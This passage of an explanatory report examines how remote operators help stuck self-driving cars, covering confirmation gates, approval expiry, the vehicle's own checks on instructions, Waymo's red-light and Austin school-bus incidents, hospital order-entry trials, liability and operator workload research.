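These requests combine two questions: whether the vehicle may break the usual rule, and whether the way is clear at that moment. A person is well placed to judge whether the rule may be broken, because that depends on what the markings or the obstruction mean, but the vehicle is better placed to judge whether the way is clear, because its sensors are on the spot and it can keep checking. The consortium's guidance gives remote assistance no safety-critical role, which fits an operator who decides only about the rule. But an operator who sees a button marked "Proceed" may believe she is also confirming that the way is clear, or may assume the car will check this and not look at the traffic at all.

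### Approval in stages

Sucan and colleagues also divide each route into segments separated by checkpoints. The car reports its progress at each checkpoint and may stop at some or all of them. The operator can then change the rest of the route.

At the fallen branch, a useful checkpoint would be just before the solid line, where the operator could see further round the bend. The operator would first approve edging forward to that point, then use the better view to decide whether to cross the line. This can correct a mistake that a confirm button would miss, because the operator makes the second decision with new information.

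Stopping for confirmation in the oncoming lane would leave the car in the path of oncoming traffic while the operator thinks. A stop halfway through a U-turn can block the whole street, as happened when a Waymo car in Austin held up an ambulance. The car should therefore stop for confirmation only where it can wait safely or still turn back. After the last such place, it should finish the manoeuvre unless its sensors detect a danger.

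### Limits on staff and speed

Waymo and Tesla have disclosed firm limits on moving a stuck car remotely. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a specially trained member of its US-based Event Response Team can prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph (3.2 km/h), with fixed steering angles, to get it onto the shoulder. As of 17 February 2026, nobody had used this tool outside training. Reuters reported that only this team could move a stopped vehicle (*Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, Interaksyon, 2026).

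According to Tesla's letter of 26 March 2026, operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, though elsewhere the letter says direct input must begin from a standstill. The system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's condition before accepting commands. Operators can also "nudge" the car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed. Markey's office argues that the ability to drive remotely makes it more important for Tesla to disclose how often its operators intervene.

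If a person stepped in front of a car that an operator was moving remotely, the car would travel about 7.8 metres before stopping at the 10 mph cap, and about 1.3 metres at the 2 mph cap. Tesla has published no delay figures, so these estimates use Motional's (300 ms for the picture and 80 ms for the command) and assume a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 m/s². Automatic braking on the car could shorten both distances. A collision at 10 mph would also have 25 times the energy of one at 2 mph, because energy grows with the square of speed.

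Moving slowly is also dangerous on a fast road, because other drivers may be approaching at full speed. Moving ten metres to reach the shoulder takes about 11 seconds at 2 mph and just over two seconds at 10 mph. A single speed cap is therefore a compromise, since walking pace makes sense where people may be close to the car, but a somewhat higher speed could be safer in a live traffic lane. Neither company explains in its letter how it chose its cap.

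Another approach is to restrict which staff can act. Waymo ties access to each tool to a certification, and operators cannot change their own permissions. Sucan and colleagues propose matching requests to operators by their credentials. These restrictions should reduce mistakes caused by inexperience, but an experienced person can still press the wrong button. They also leave fewer people to answer requests, which matters most when requests pile up, as they did during the San Francisco power cut.

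### When an approval goes stale

An approval applies to the scene the operator saw, and that scene may have changed by the time the car acts. How quickly this matters at the fallen branch depends on how far she can see. Assume that an unseen vehicle is just beyond the visible stretch of road. The longest safe gap between her last look and the moment the car pulls out is then:

longest safe gap = visible distance beyond the branch / speed of oncoming traffic − time needed to pass

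If she can see 200 metres beyond the branch and traffic travels at 50 km/h, an unseen vehicle needs at least 14.4 seconds to arrive. If the car needs ten seconds to pull out, pass and return to its lane, it must start within 4.4 seconds of her last look, and that leaves no safety margin. If the bend limits the view to 120 metres, a vehicle could arrive in 8.6 seconds. That is less than the ten seconds the car needs, so even an instant approval would be too late.

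A confirmation that takes four seconds leaves only 0.4 of the 4.4 seconds, and any network delay would reduce that further. Requiring confirmation could therefore make the crossing more dangerous if the car relied on the operator's view of the traffic, so software has to check the lane again after she confirms.

The car may also calculate a new path while the remote operator is reading the prompt, so that she approves a route the car has already replaced. Linking each approval to one version of the path prevents this, because any significant change cancels the approval. Chen's application creates a longer-lasting risk by allowing an artificial-intelligence operator to answer requests based on a person's earlier response. For example, the artificial-intelligence operator might reuse permission to cross a solid line at some roadworks after the workers had moved the cones.

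Some companies describe protection against outdated commands. May Mobility says in its reply to Markey that its system blocks expired commands, but it mentions this under cybersecurity and doesn't say how long a command stays valid. Motional's car evaluates its surroundings when it is about to execute a command, and can reject the command.

A short time limit on approval can become tiresome if oncoming cars keep arriving and each one cancels the approval. Separating permission to cross the line from the judgement that the lane is clear also helps here. The permission can remain valid while the same branch blocks the same lane, perhaps for a minute or two. The car should check continuously whether the lane is clear, because that can change within seconds. The operator then approves once, and the car waits for a suitable gap.

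### What a sound gate does

A good confirmation step identifies the hazard to the operator, rechecks the scene when the software sends the command, and puts a time limit on the approval.

1. The operator selects "Pass on the left". The screen shows the live view of the oncoming lane with the text "Crosses solid line. View ends at bend, 120 m." Beside it are two well-separated buttons, "Cross line" and "Wait".
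2. When she presses "Cross line", the software compares the latest sensor data with the scene on which she based her choice. If a van has appeared, it holds the command and highlights the van.
3. If nothing relevant has changed, the command goes to the car with an expiry time and the identity of the approved path.
4. If the approval expires before the car moves, the screen shows that it has expired and why, so that the operator doesn't assume the car is on its way.

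When the view is only 120 metres, the confirmation text should lead the operator to choose "Wait" or send the car to a checkpoint with a better view. "Are you sure?" would give her no reason to do either.

Naming the hazard in a confirmation prompt works only if the warning is usually relevant. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial with 134 prescribers, 83 of 243 alerts about a group of blood thinners (34.2%) led the prescriber to change the order. The researchers credit careful design, user testing and limiting alerts to cases with a clear recommendation. Remote operators would similarly lose trust in a prompt that showed "crosses solid line" for every harmless detour around a parked van.

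### Trials in hospital ordering systems

None of the experiments with remote operators described so far measured how a confirmation step changes the number of errors. Kettwich and colleagues' workstation had operators tick a list of conditions before "Give Clearance", but their study did not compare it with a version without the list. Tener and Lanir's prototype had a "Confirm" button for rerouting, but participants rated the interface as a whole. Randomised studies of confirmation steps have been done in hospitals, where clinicians sometimes order drugs and tests on a computer for the wrong patient.

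To count wrong-patient orders, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched for orders that a clinician placed, quickly withdrew and placed again for a different patient. The clinician had to withdraw the order within ten minutes and place the new one within another ten, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. Of the 223 such events that the researchers checked, 170 (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. They estimated that clinicians at four hospitals made 5,246 of these errors in 2009, a rate of 58 per 100,000 orders according to Columbia University.

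The researchers then randomly assigned clinicians to one of two gates or to none. The trial covered 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions.

| Gate | What the clinician had to do | Odds of an error event compared with no gate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Click once to confirm the displayed name, gender and age | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Re-entry | Enter the patient's initials, gender and age | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.71) |

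Confirming the patient with one click lowered the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and re-entering the patient's details lowered them by about 40%. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so the advantage of re-entry is unlikely to be chance. A clinician can click without reading, but has to have a particular patient in mind to enter the details. Re-entry takes longer, and *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* cites a figure of 6.6 extra seconds per session. In the article's own emergency department, a similar check added 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 seconds for clinicians who knew the system better.

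*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) studied a different confirmation step in five emergency departments over two years. Clinicians had to confirm the patient's identity in a box that they could not close for the first 2.5 seconds. Errors immediately fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch, and were still 24.8% lower after two years. The study was not randomised, so other changes in the departments could have contributed, but the immediate fall remained when the researchers used hospital inpatients as a comparison group. The effect also shrank only slightly over two years, which is encouraging given concerns about habituation.

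These results apply best to an operator who answers for the wrong car. That error closely resembles placing an order for the wrong patient, and having the operator re-enter the car's number or street might well prevent some of these mistakes. The results apply less well to an operator who misjudges the gap in front of a van. A computer can check a patient's initials against its records, but software may be unable to determine whether the gap is big enough.

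The way Adelman and colleagues counted errors supports the same conclusion. They recorded an error only if the clinician noticed and corrected it within minutes, so their measure captures slips but leaves out mistakes nobody noticed. A clinician can also withdraw an order before a nurse gives the drug, while an operator may have only a second or two to stop a car that has pulled out.

Remote operators might also become less habituated to a gate than hospital staff, because it could appear only before risky manoeuvres, whereas the hospital gates appeared at the start of ordering sessions, even for routine orders. But the car may reject some wrong instructions anyway, so a gate would prevent fewer additional errors than it catches.

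Hospitals have also reduced wrong-patient orders without adding a confirmation step. In *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of more than 2.5 million orders, errors were less frequent when the screen displayed the patient's photograph, and clinicians lost no time. Columbia University describes a before-and-after study in a newborn intensive care unit, where the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36% after the unit replaced names such as "Babygirl Jackson" with "Wendysgirl Jackson". Neither study was randomised, but an operations centre could easily copy both ideas by giving its cars distinctive names and showing a picture of the street beside every command.

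### A near-hard stop

A check that is harder to override can prevent more unwanted actions, but also more necessary ones. At two hospitals in Philadelphia, Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a nearly "hard stop" alert meant to keep clinicians from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a particular antibiotic. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the alert or to standard practice.

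The desired response to an alert was not reordering the drug within ten minutes. Penn Medicine reports that this followed 57.2% of alerts in the near-hard-stop group and 13.5% in the control group. After six months, the university's review board ended the trial because four patients had received necessary treatment late. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four came to harm.

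Of the 194 near-hard-stop alerts, 111 had the desired response. About 26 would have had it anyway at the control group's rate, so the stop held back roughly 85 additional orders. There were four serious delays, or about one for every 21 of those orders. This ratio is uncertain because there were so few delays, and the trial did not establish how many of the 85 orders would have caused harm.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. It names the four delays as an exception, along with a study in which surgical infections rose after an alert meant to shorten antibiotic treatment.

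In remote operation, a hard stop on "Cross line" is dangerous when crossing is the only way to clear the road for an ambulance. A stranded car can do harm within minutes, so a three-day delay in a hospital is not a direct guide to how long a block is tolerable. It would be better to send the blocked request to a senior operator immediately and limit how long it can wait. If the remaining hazard is certain and severe, such as a train approaching a level crossing, no one should be able to override the stop.

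### Errors prevented and time lost

Whether a gate is worthwhile depends on how often operators choose wrongly and how many of those choices the gate catches. If *e* is the share of wrong choices and *c* the share of them that it catches:

confirmations per error prevented = 1 / (*e* × *c*)

Suppose, with invented rates, that 1 in 200 choices requiring extra confirmation is wrong and the confirmation step catches 30% of these errors. It then prevents one error per 667 confirmations, or one per 4,000 if habituation cuts the catch rate to 5%. The table calculates the delay from the 4.2 seconds that clinicians spent on average on the confirmation box in Green and colleagues' study. Its middle row uses the reduction that study found after two years as the catch rate.

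| Wrong choices caught | Confirmations per error prevented | Total delay per error prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 667 | 47 minutes |
| 24.8% | 806 | 56 minutes |
| 5% | 4,000 | 4 hours 40 minutes |

Green and colleagues calculated that each prevented error took 1.5 hours of doctors' time, or about 1,300 boxes at 4.2 seconds each. That lies between the first and last rows. Each doctor spent an average of only 2.1 minutes per shift on the boxes, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The study's two-year result also suggests that a fall from 30% to 5% is a pessimistic assumption for a gate of this kind, though remote operators might respond differently.

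In the first row, the gate is worthwhile if avoiding one wrong choice justifies keeping cars stopped for a total of 47 minutes. Avoiding a head-on collision clearly justifies that and avoiding a five-minute detour does not, but most wrong choices lead to neither. If only one in 100 would have caused a collision, because the car or another driver would have reacted in the other 99, the gate prevents one collision for every 66,700 confirmations, which add about 78 hours of delay. That may still be acceptable when the cars wait at the kerb, but it is harder to justify on a fast road, where every extra second exposes a stopped car to traffic from behind.

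Extra confirmation works better when fewer actions require it. Suppose operators answer 10,000 requests. They make five wrong choices in the 1,000 requests that involve risky actions and one in the other 9,000. Requiring extra confirmation only for the risky actions would cover five of the six wrong choices with a tenth of the prompts.

| Actions gated | Catch rate | Confirmations | Errors prevented |
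|---|---|---|---|
| Risky actions only | 30% | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| All actions | 30% | 10,000 | 1.8 |
| All actions, with habituation | 5% | 10,000 | 0.3 |

Requiring confirmation for every action, instead of only a few, adds 9,000 confirmations and prevents only 0.3 more errors. If the extra prompts make operators less attentive, confirming every action prevents fewer errors than confirming only a few. The case for limiting confirmation to a few actions therefore depends partly on how quickly operators stop paying attention to the prompts, which a company would have to measure among its own operators.

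In Sucan and colleagues' application, the system can send an operator archived images with questions to keep her alert when she has had nothing to do for a while. A company could similarly use a simulator to present old scenes with a proposed manoeuvre that is known to be wrong. It could calculate the catch rate by comparing how many errors reach the simulated car with and without the extra confirmation, then repeat the test after several months to see whether the rate had fallen.

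## The vehicle's own check on instructions, and errors that passed it

The automated driving system decides whether to carry out each instruction, even one that has gone through a confirmation gate. This check is the last protection against an operator's error. It can stop an instruction that would drive the car into a van, but is much less able to catch an operator's wrong answer about what a light or sign means.

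### What the car tests

When the operator at the fallen branch sends "Pass on the left", the car's software has to check whether the message is recent and still fits the scene, whether the path is free, and whether the manoeuvre breaks a rule before the car moves. No company has published its full method, but the letters to Markey and ordinary engineering practice give a fair idea of how these checks work.

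The system should measure the age of the remote operator's message from the moment the camera recorded the image she judged. Measuring only from the sending time would leave out the seconds she spent studying the street.

The software checks whether the instruction still fits by comparing the current scene with the scene at the time of its request. If a resident has since dragged the branch to the kerb, "Pass on the left" would send the car over a solid line for no reason. That path might be clear, so only comparing the two scenes would reveal the problem.

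Whether the path is free is a matter of geometry. The software predicts where the car will be at each moment of the manoeuvre and where every other road user is likely to be, and requires a minimum gap between them throughout:

distance(car at time *t*, road user *i* at time *t*) ≥ safety margin, for every road user *i* and every *t* until the manoeuvre ends

A van meets this condition if it clears the branch three seconds before the car pulls out, but not if it arrives while the car is in the oncoming lane. Motional writes in its letter, for example, that if its software detects an object in the planned path, the car will not proceed, whatever the operator suggested. The condition covers only road users that the software has detected, so a careful design also assumes that a vehicle might come out of the space hidden by the bend.

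The test for traffic rules differs from the other three because the operator's answer can change its result. The car asked for help because its only path crossed a solid line. If the rule against crossing still applied after she approved the path, her approval would have no effect. The software therefore has to set that one rule aside while still enforcing the others, such as the speed limit.

### When the car refuses

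May Mobility says its system can adjust or delay an operator's suggestion, as well as accept or reject it. At the branch, the car might take a slightly wider path than the operator drew, or wait for the van before going.

If the car rejects the instruction outright, it usually stays where it is. A Motional car remains in a minimal risk condition when remote help cannot resolve the situation, and the company may send staff to the scene. An Aurora truck that gets no answer carries out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

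A refusal can also leave the operator unable to proceed. If she tells the shuttle at the puddle to continue and the software still registers a solid object there, the path test fails and the shuttle doesn't move, even if she sends the command again. As with a greyed-out button, she needs to see the reason to know whether to relabel a false obstacle, renew an expired answer or call a field team.

A car that rejects a bad instruction may still be in danger if it is standing in the middle of a junction. After the San Francisco power cut, Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, pointed to cars that had stopped in intersections and active traffic lanes. He has argued for four years that the definition of a minimal risk condition in SAE J3016 needs a lower limit on what counts as one. Without such a limit, a company could describe almost any standstill as a safe outcome.

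### Which limits an operator may override

Designers also have to decide which test results an operator may overrule. In discussing their tablet prototype, Tener and Lanir propose that the operator should be able to override logical constraints, such as a solid line that keeps the car stuck behind an animal in the road, or a shadow that the software has mistaken for an object, but not physical obstacles, such as a wall or a deep puddle.

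The proposal gives the operator and the vehicle the work each does best, since people understand what a line is for and sensors measure distances well. It is hard to apply between the extremes. The puddle that stopped the German Aerospace Center's test shuttle was harmless, while the one Tener and Lanir describe is deep enough to count as a physical obstacle. An operator cannot tell from the camera image how deep a puddle is.

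An operator can also change whether the car treats an object as a physical obstacle by relabelling it. Tener and Lanir describe a car that detects something moving ahead but cannot tell a falling rock from a flying plastic bag, and they would let the operator add that information. If she labels a rock as a bag, the car no longer has a physical obstacle as grounds for refusing her instruction. The ban on overriding physical obstacles therefore protects people only if the operator has not changed the car's own classification.

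A deeper problem is that Tener and Lanir's criterion would let an operator override a red light or a school bus's stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus. In the United States, drivers in both directions generally have to stop when a school bus on an undivided road flashes its red lights and extends this arm. Neither a red light nor a stop arm on the far side of the road blocks the car's path, so both are logical constraints under that criterion. But a red light protects crossing drivers who have a green light and don't expect a car to pull out, and a stop arm protects children, including a child still hidden by the bus. The solid line at the branch may serve a similar purpose, since road authorities often paint solid lines where drivers cannot see far enough to overtake.

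A better criterion would be whether the car can itself check for the danger the rule protects against. On a long, straight street, the car's sensors can detect that the oncoming lane is empty, so permission to cross the line adds little risk. Beside a loading school bus, they cannot detect every child who might run out, so one operator's answer is a weak reason to set the rule aside, even though no object blocks the car's path.

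### What the companies told Senator Markey

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies said their automated driving systems will ignore dangerous or outdated guidance from an operator and choose the safest course. But the companies' wording varies in strength. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Nuro wrote that its system is designed to override inputs that could create a safety risk. Waymo wrote only that its system can reject suggestions if it determines that doing so is appropriate.

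Unlike Waymo, which describes an ability, Zoox promises a result. That promise could hold without exception only if the software always interpreted its surroundings correctly, in which case it would seldom need a person's help. Motional's example of an object in the path is more modest and more believable, because the car can detect such a conflict with its own sensors.

### A red light in San Francisco

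In January 2024 a Waymo car waiting at an intersection in San Francisco began to move while the light was red, according to Waymo's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator for vehicle safety (NHTSA, 2024). As the car headed north into the intersection, it detected a moped travelling east and braked. The rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car, which had stopped by then. The car touched neither the moped nor the rider, and Waymo reported no injuries.

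Waymo's account doesn't mention a remote operator. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman attributes the car's move to an operator's incorrect command, citing a Forbes article. Koopman is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for more than 25 years. Neither account gives the question the operator answered or the exact command. Koopman infers from the incident that Waymo's operators appear to help decide what colour a traffic light is. If so, the operator gave a wrong answer about the signal. That is plausible, but the evidence that an operator was involved is second-hand.

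The car's obstacle check seems to have worked, since the car detected the moped, braked and avoided a collision. The rider still fell, presumably because the car looked like a threat, as Koopman suggests. A car can cause a crash even when it keeps its distance, because other people react to its movements.

Waymo's update later that month corrected the year and the car's mileage and clarified the narrative, but it still doesn't explain why the car moved. The form lists the driver or operator type as "None", which matters for anyone using public crash data to count operators' errors. Markey had asked the companies to describe every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional answered that it had none. Aurora repeated that its operators only give advice, and May Mobility treated the details as confidential and referred him to the regulator's published incident data.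 If those reports resemble Waymo's, they don't show whether an operator was involved.

### A school bus in Austin

The evidence is much better for an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its first findings in March under case number HWY26FH007. This account follows the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

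At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather and daylight, a school bus heading west stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. The street has two through lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider. The bus flashed its red lights and extended both stop arms. An empty Waymo car heading east in the left lane was the first vehicle to stop.

While the car was stopped, three other vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The car sent its operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle then passed in the eastbound lane to the car's right. The operator, who worked at Waymo's site in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there were no crashes.

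Markey's office asks whether the operator held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown them an outdated picture. The operator's location makes both explanations unlikely. Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its staff in the Philippines, and the typical delay to its American sites is a fraction of a second. The stop arms were still out when the car went past, so a more recent picture would have shown the same danger.

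The office's third question, why the car followed the wrong answer, matters most. The car had stopped correctly before it asked for help. It then committed a violation by following the operator's answer, and its own check did not prevent this. The incident contradicts the general assurance that vehicles ignore dangerous advice, but not Waymo's narrower statement that its system can reject a suggestion.

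It is unknown why the operator answered "No". It may have been a slip, in which the operator knew the right answer but clicked the wrong button. It may instead have been a mistake, if the lights were hard to see on the video or the operator took "active signals" to mean turn signals. Four vehicles had driven past the bus before the operator answered, which may also have contributed, because a bus looks as if it isn't loading when drivers don't stop for it. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause in March, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

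The software itself also made errors around school buses. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, the agency opened an evaluation in October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo car had passed a bus in Atlanta. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the defect could make a car slow or stop for a bus with flashing lights or extended stop arms and then pass it. Waymo said it had updated all affected vehicles by November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA is now examining happened later. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

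To a bystander, the software defect and the operator's error look the same, because in both cases the car stops, waits and then drives past the bus. Telling them apart requires the company's records, so outsiders cannot know whether operators contributed to the other school bus incidents. The Austin case became known after the school district had reported a series of violations, and the bus carried cameras that film passing vehicles. On an ordinary street, an operator's error that causes no crash may leave no record outside the company.

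### Why the check did not catch the wrong answer

The table shows the results of the four tests for both incidents. The San Francisco results are based on the assumptions that Koopman is right about the operator and that the question was about the light.

| Test | Red light, San Francisco | School bus, Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Is the message recent? | No sign of an outdated message | A newer picture would have shown the same stop arms |
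| Does it fit the scene? | Yes, the car was still at the same light | Yes, the bus was still there |
| Is the path free? | Yes, until the car detected the moped | Yes, the bus was on the other side of the road |
| Does it break a rule? | Only if the software counts the light as red | Only if the software counts the signals as active |

Only the last test could have kept either car in place from the start, and its result depended on the very fact that the operator got wrong. The rule for the bus has this form:

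if there is a school bus *and* its signals are active, stay stopped

When the operator answered "No", the software treated the second condition as false and stopped applying the rule. It could then follow its version of the traffic law correctly and still break the law, because the operator's answer was wrong. More accurate distance measurements would not have helped, since the distance to the bus was never in doubt.

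To catch such an error, the car needs its own estimate of the disputed fact, and it has to weigh the answer against that estimate. Bayes' rule shows how. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and an answer multiplies them:

odds after "No" = odds before × P("No" if signals are active) / P("No" if they are not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators answer this question wrongly 2% of the time, whether the correct answer is "Yes" or "No". A "No" then multiplies the odds that the correct answer is "Yes" by 0.02/0.98, or about 0.02.

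| Software's estimate that signals are active | After one "No" | After two independent "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 80% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 67% | 4% |

A car that was 99% sure it could not go should stay where it is after one "No" that would let it go, because the operator is more likely to be wrong than the software. But cars mostly ask when they are unsure, and the same answer would take a car from 50% to 98% confident that it could go. The check is therefore weakest when the car is unsure and most needs an answer.

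Whether 98% is enough depends on how bad each error is. A needless wait behind a parked bus wastes perhaps a minute, while passing a loading bus could kill a child. If the second error is 1,000 times as bad as the first, the car should go only when the probability of active signals is below about 0.1%. In the table, one "No" never brings the probability that low. Two would be enough for the car that started at 50%, provided the second operator doesn't just repeat the first one's error.

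This is a reason to treat the two answers differently. A "Yes" can take effect at once because it only keeps the car in place, but a "No" should need more support, such as a second operator's answer or a clear view of folded stop arms. The car could also wait, since a loading bus soon leaves. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't cover how confident Waymo's software was or how it weighed the answer, so it is unclear whether the car disregarded evidence of its own.

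### Whether a filter, a warning or a gate would have helped

A filter can remove a dangerous option only if the software recognises the danger. In Austin, a filter could have withheld "No" whenever the car detected an extended stop arm with reasonable confidence. The car had stopped on its own and sent a question about a school bus, so it had detected something relevant. But a filter that reacted to every stationary school bus would also leave cars stuck beside empty, parked ones. In San Francisco, a filter would have worked if the camera could read the light, but not if the car had requested help because it couldn't.

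A warning would have been more likely to work in Austin. The screen could have shown an enlarged picture of the side of the bus, with the stop arm outlined, next to the answer buttons. That would help an operator who had overlooked the arm or misunderstood "active signals". It would be less help to an operator who had decided from the other traffic that the bus wasn't loading, unless the text also named the arm. At the red light, the useful warning would have been about the moped approaching from the left, if the car could detect it before setting off. Crossing traffic moving at full speed is also evidence that the other road has a green light.

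The Austin operator had to classify a bus, and the quoted prompt did not include a warning that "No" would send the car past it. Buttons marked "Stay stopped" and "No signals, pass the bus" would have made the consequence clear and a slip easier to notice.

A plain confirm button would probably have caught a slip in either city but missed a mistake. Asking the operator for separate observations could catch some mistakes too. For the bus, she might have to answer "Are red lights flashing?" and "Is a stop arm out?" For the traffic light, she might have to enter the colour she sees, and the software could compare it with its own reading and with the movement of crossing traffic. Approval in stages suits the fallen branch but would be a poor choice at a red light, because a car that edges into the intersection can startle a rider before anyone gives the second approval.

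The operator can also keep watching after answering. Tener and Lanir expect an operator to monitor each command until the car has resolved the situation, although they recognise that this may use up much of the time that remote assistance saves. In Austin, an operator who watched the car pull away might have noticed the stop arms and halted it, if she had a stop button and a second or two to react. In its account, the NTSB doesn't mention whether the operator was still watching.

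### Who answers for bad advice

Koopman's argument begins with the tasks that companies may give their operators. These include interpreting unusual signals and the gestures of people directing traffic, deciding when a car should take its turn at a crowded four-way stop, and judging whether a shape on the road is a person or an optical effect. Operators may also have to decide whether a car can safely move after a crash, which already happens in practice. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an operator in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The student had walked to the kerb after the impact, and nothing suggests that the operator made an error, but a wrong decision in that situation could seriously injure someone.

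Koopman concludes that an operator has a safety role if her decision can harm road users, whether or not she has a steering wheel. He illustrates this with a crash in San Francisco in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. The car didn't wait for its remote operator. Koopman imagines a case in which the car waited, and the operator told it to pull over and then ignored signs that someone was trapped underneath. He doubts that many people would consider that operator blameless.

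The industry replies that advising a vehicle is different from driving it. Aurora cites an industry consortium's guidance that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions and that the automated driving system alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. Nuro calls its software the vehicle's only driver. Waymo stresses that its operators respond to requests and do not monitor the cars, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Star.

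A commenter on Koopman's essay makes the same case with an analogy. If a control centre tells a vehicle that its door is closed, the vehicle remains responsible for moving off on that information, and the centre has not become the driver. The commenter would let operators override rules for comfortable driving but never the core protection against collisions. The analogy is partly fair, but a false report that the door is closed can injure a passenger, and the commenter accepts that the control centre plays a part in safety.

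The most specific evidence for the industry's position comes from Aurora, whose safety requirements state that a missing answer should not affect the safety of the truck. That requirement is sensible, but it doesn't cover wrong answers. A car that gets no answer stays put or finds a safe place to stop, while one that gets a wrong answer may start moving. Waymo's car in Austin was stationary until the operator replied. Koopman therefore has the stronger argument about whether operators have a safety role.

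Koopman doesn't want to put the legal blame on operators, but he objects to an arrangement in which the person who gave bad advice is not responsible because the computer was driving, while the law may offer no effective way to hold a computer to account. He expects this arrangement to push companies towards the cheapest staff they can find, or towards chatbots, because advice that officially has no bearing on safety doesn't have to meet a safety standard.

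Koopman prefers to hold the manufacturer responsible for negligent driving whenever the computer is engaged, even if an operator's advice caused the negligence, because the computer accepted the advice. The alternative, holding the operator responsible, would require at least a licence, performance monitoring, an adequate view of the scene and adequate control over the vehicle. Koopman advises against this because the operator could become a "moral crumple zone", a person who mainly serves to absorb the blame for a machine's failure. He also wants companies to record which person took part in each interaction.

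Tener and Lanir's proposal would let an operator permit a car to cross a solid line. They consider it important to determine who is liable if the car then crashes, but they don't suggest an answer. Koopman's rule would make the manufacturer liable, which would also give it a financial reason to improve the check that let the bad advice through.

The companies' letters describe two ways of dealing with operator errors. When May Mobility finds that an operator could have handled an interaction better, it simulates the event for training and counsels the operator individually. It dismisses operators whose errors persist or are severe enough. Aurora investigates how the error occurred and may change its tools or processes as a result. In the Austin case, retraining or dismissing the operator would not change the question's wording, and a single "No" could still send the next car past a loading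 bus.

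## Workload and error in experiments with remote operators

Nobody can tell from the Austin incident how often remote operators answer wrongly, or whether a different screen would have helped. Researchers study these questions in experiments, mostly with simulated vehicles. Most of these studies measure how quickly people answer and how hard the work feels to them, while far fewer count wrong decisions.

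### How researchers measure workload and awareness

The NASA-TLX questionnaire asks people to rate a task's mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, as well as their own performance. Researchers often report only the average, which can hide high ratings on individual items. Suppose an operator rates mental demand at 15 out of 21, time pressure and effort at 14 each, frustration at 9, performance at 6 (a low score means she thinks she did well) and physical demand at 2. Her average is 10, just below the middle of the scale, largely because clicking buttons is not physically tiring. She answers after the task, so ten frantic seconds may barely affect her ratings.

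Lower workload does not guarantee fewer errors. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle* (Musicant, Botzer and Richmond-Hacham, 2024), 148 people remotely drove a simulated car through a city, with the camera at a driver's eye height or on the roof. Participants finished most tasks faster with the roof camera and reported less mental demand and frustration, but the collision rate did not change.

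Sensors on the body can track workload from moment to moment. *Multimodal Assessment of Mental Workload During Automated Vehicle Remote Assistance* (2025) analyses recordings from 37 people in the German Aerospace Center's workplace experiment. Pupil width and skin conductance changed with the difficulty of the added memory task, while heart rate and blinking showed no significant change. Software using pupil width and skin conductance correctly identified whether a participant was doing no memory task, the easier one or the harder one 58% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It correctly identified whether there was any memory task 77% of the time, compared with 67% for always answering "yes". An interface that simplified itself whenever this software detected strain would often do so at the wrong moment.

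For situation awareness, the same experiment used a questionnaire called SART, which combines three ratings:

score = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

An operator who rates her understanding at 6 out of 7, the demand at 3 and her supply of attention at 5 scores 8. If the scene becomes busier and she raises the demand to 5, her score drops to 6, even though she understands the scene just as well. Some of the drop that Schrank and colleagues found with the harder memory task may therefore reflect busier operators rather than poorer understanding.

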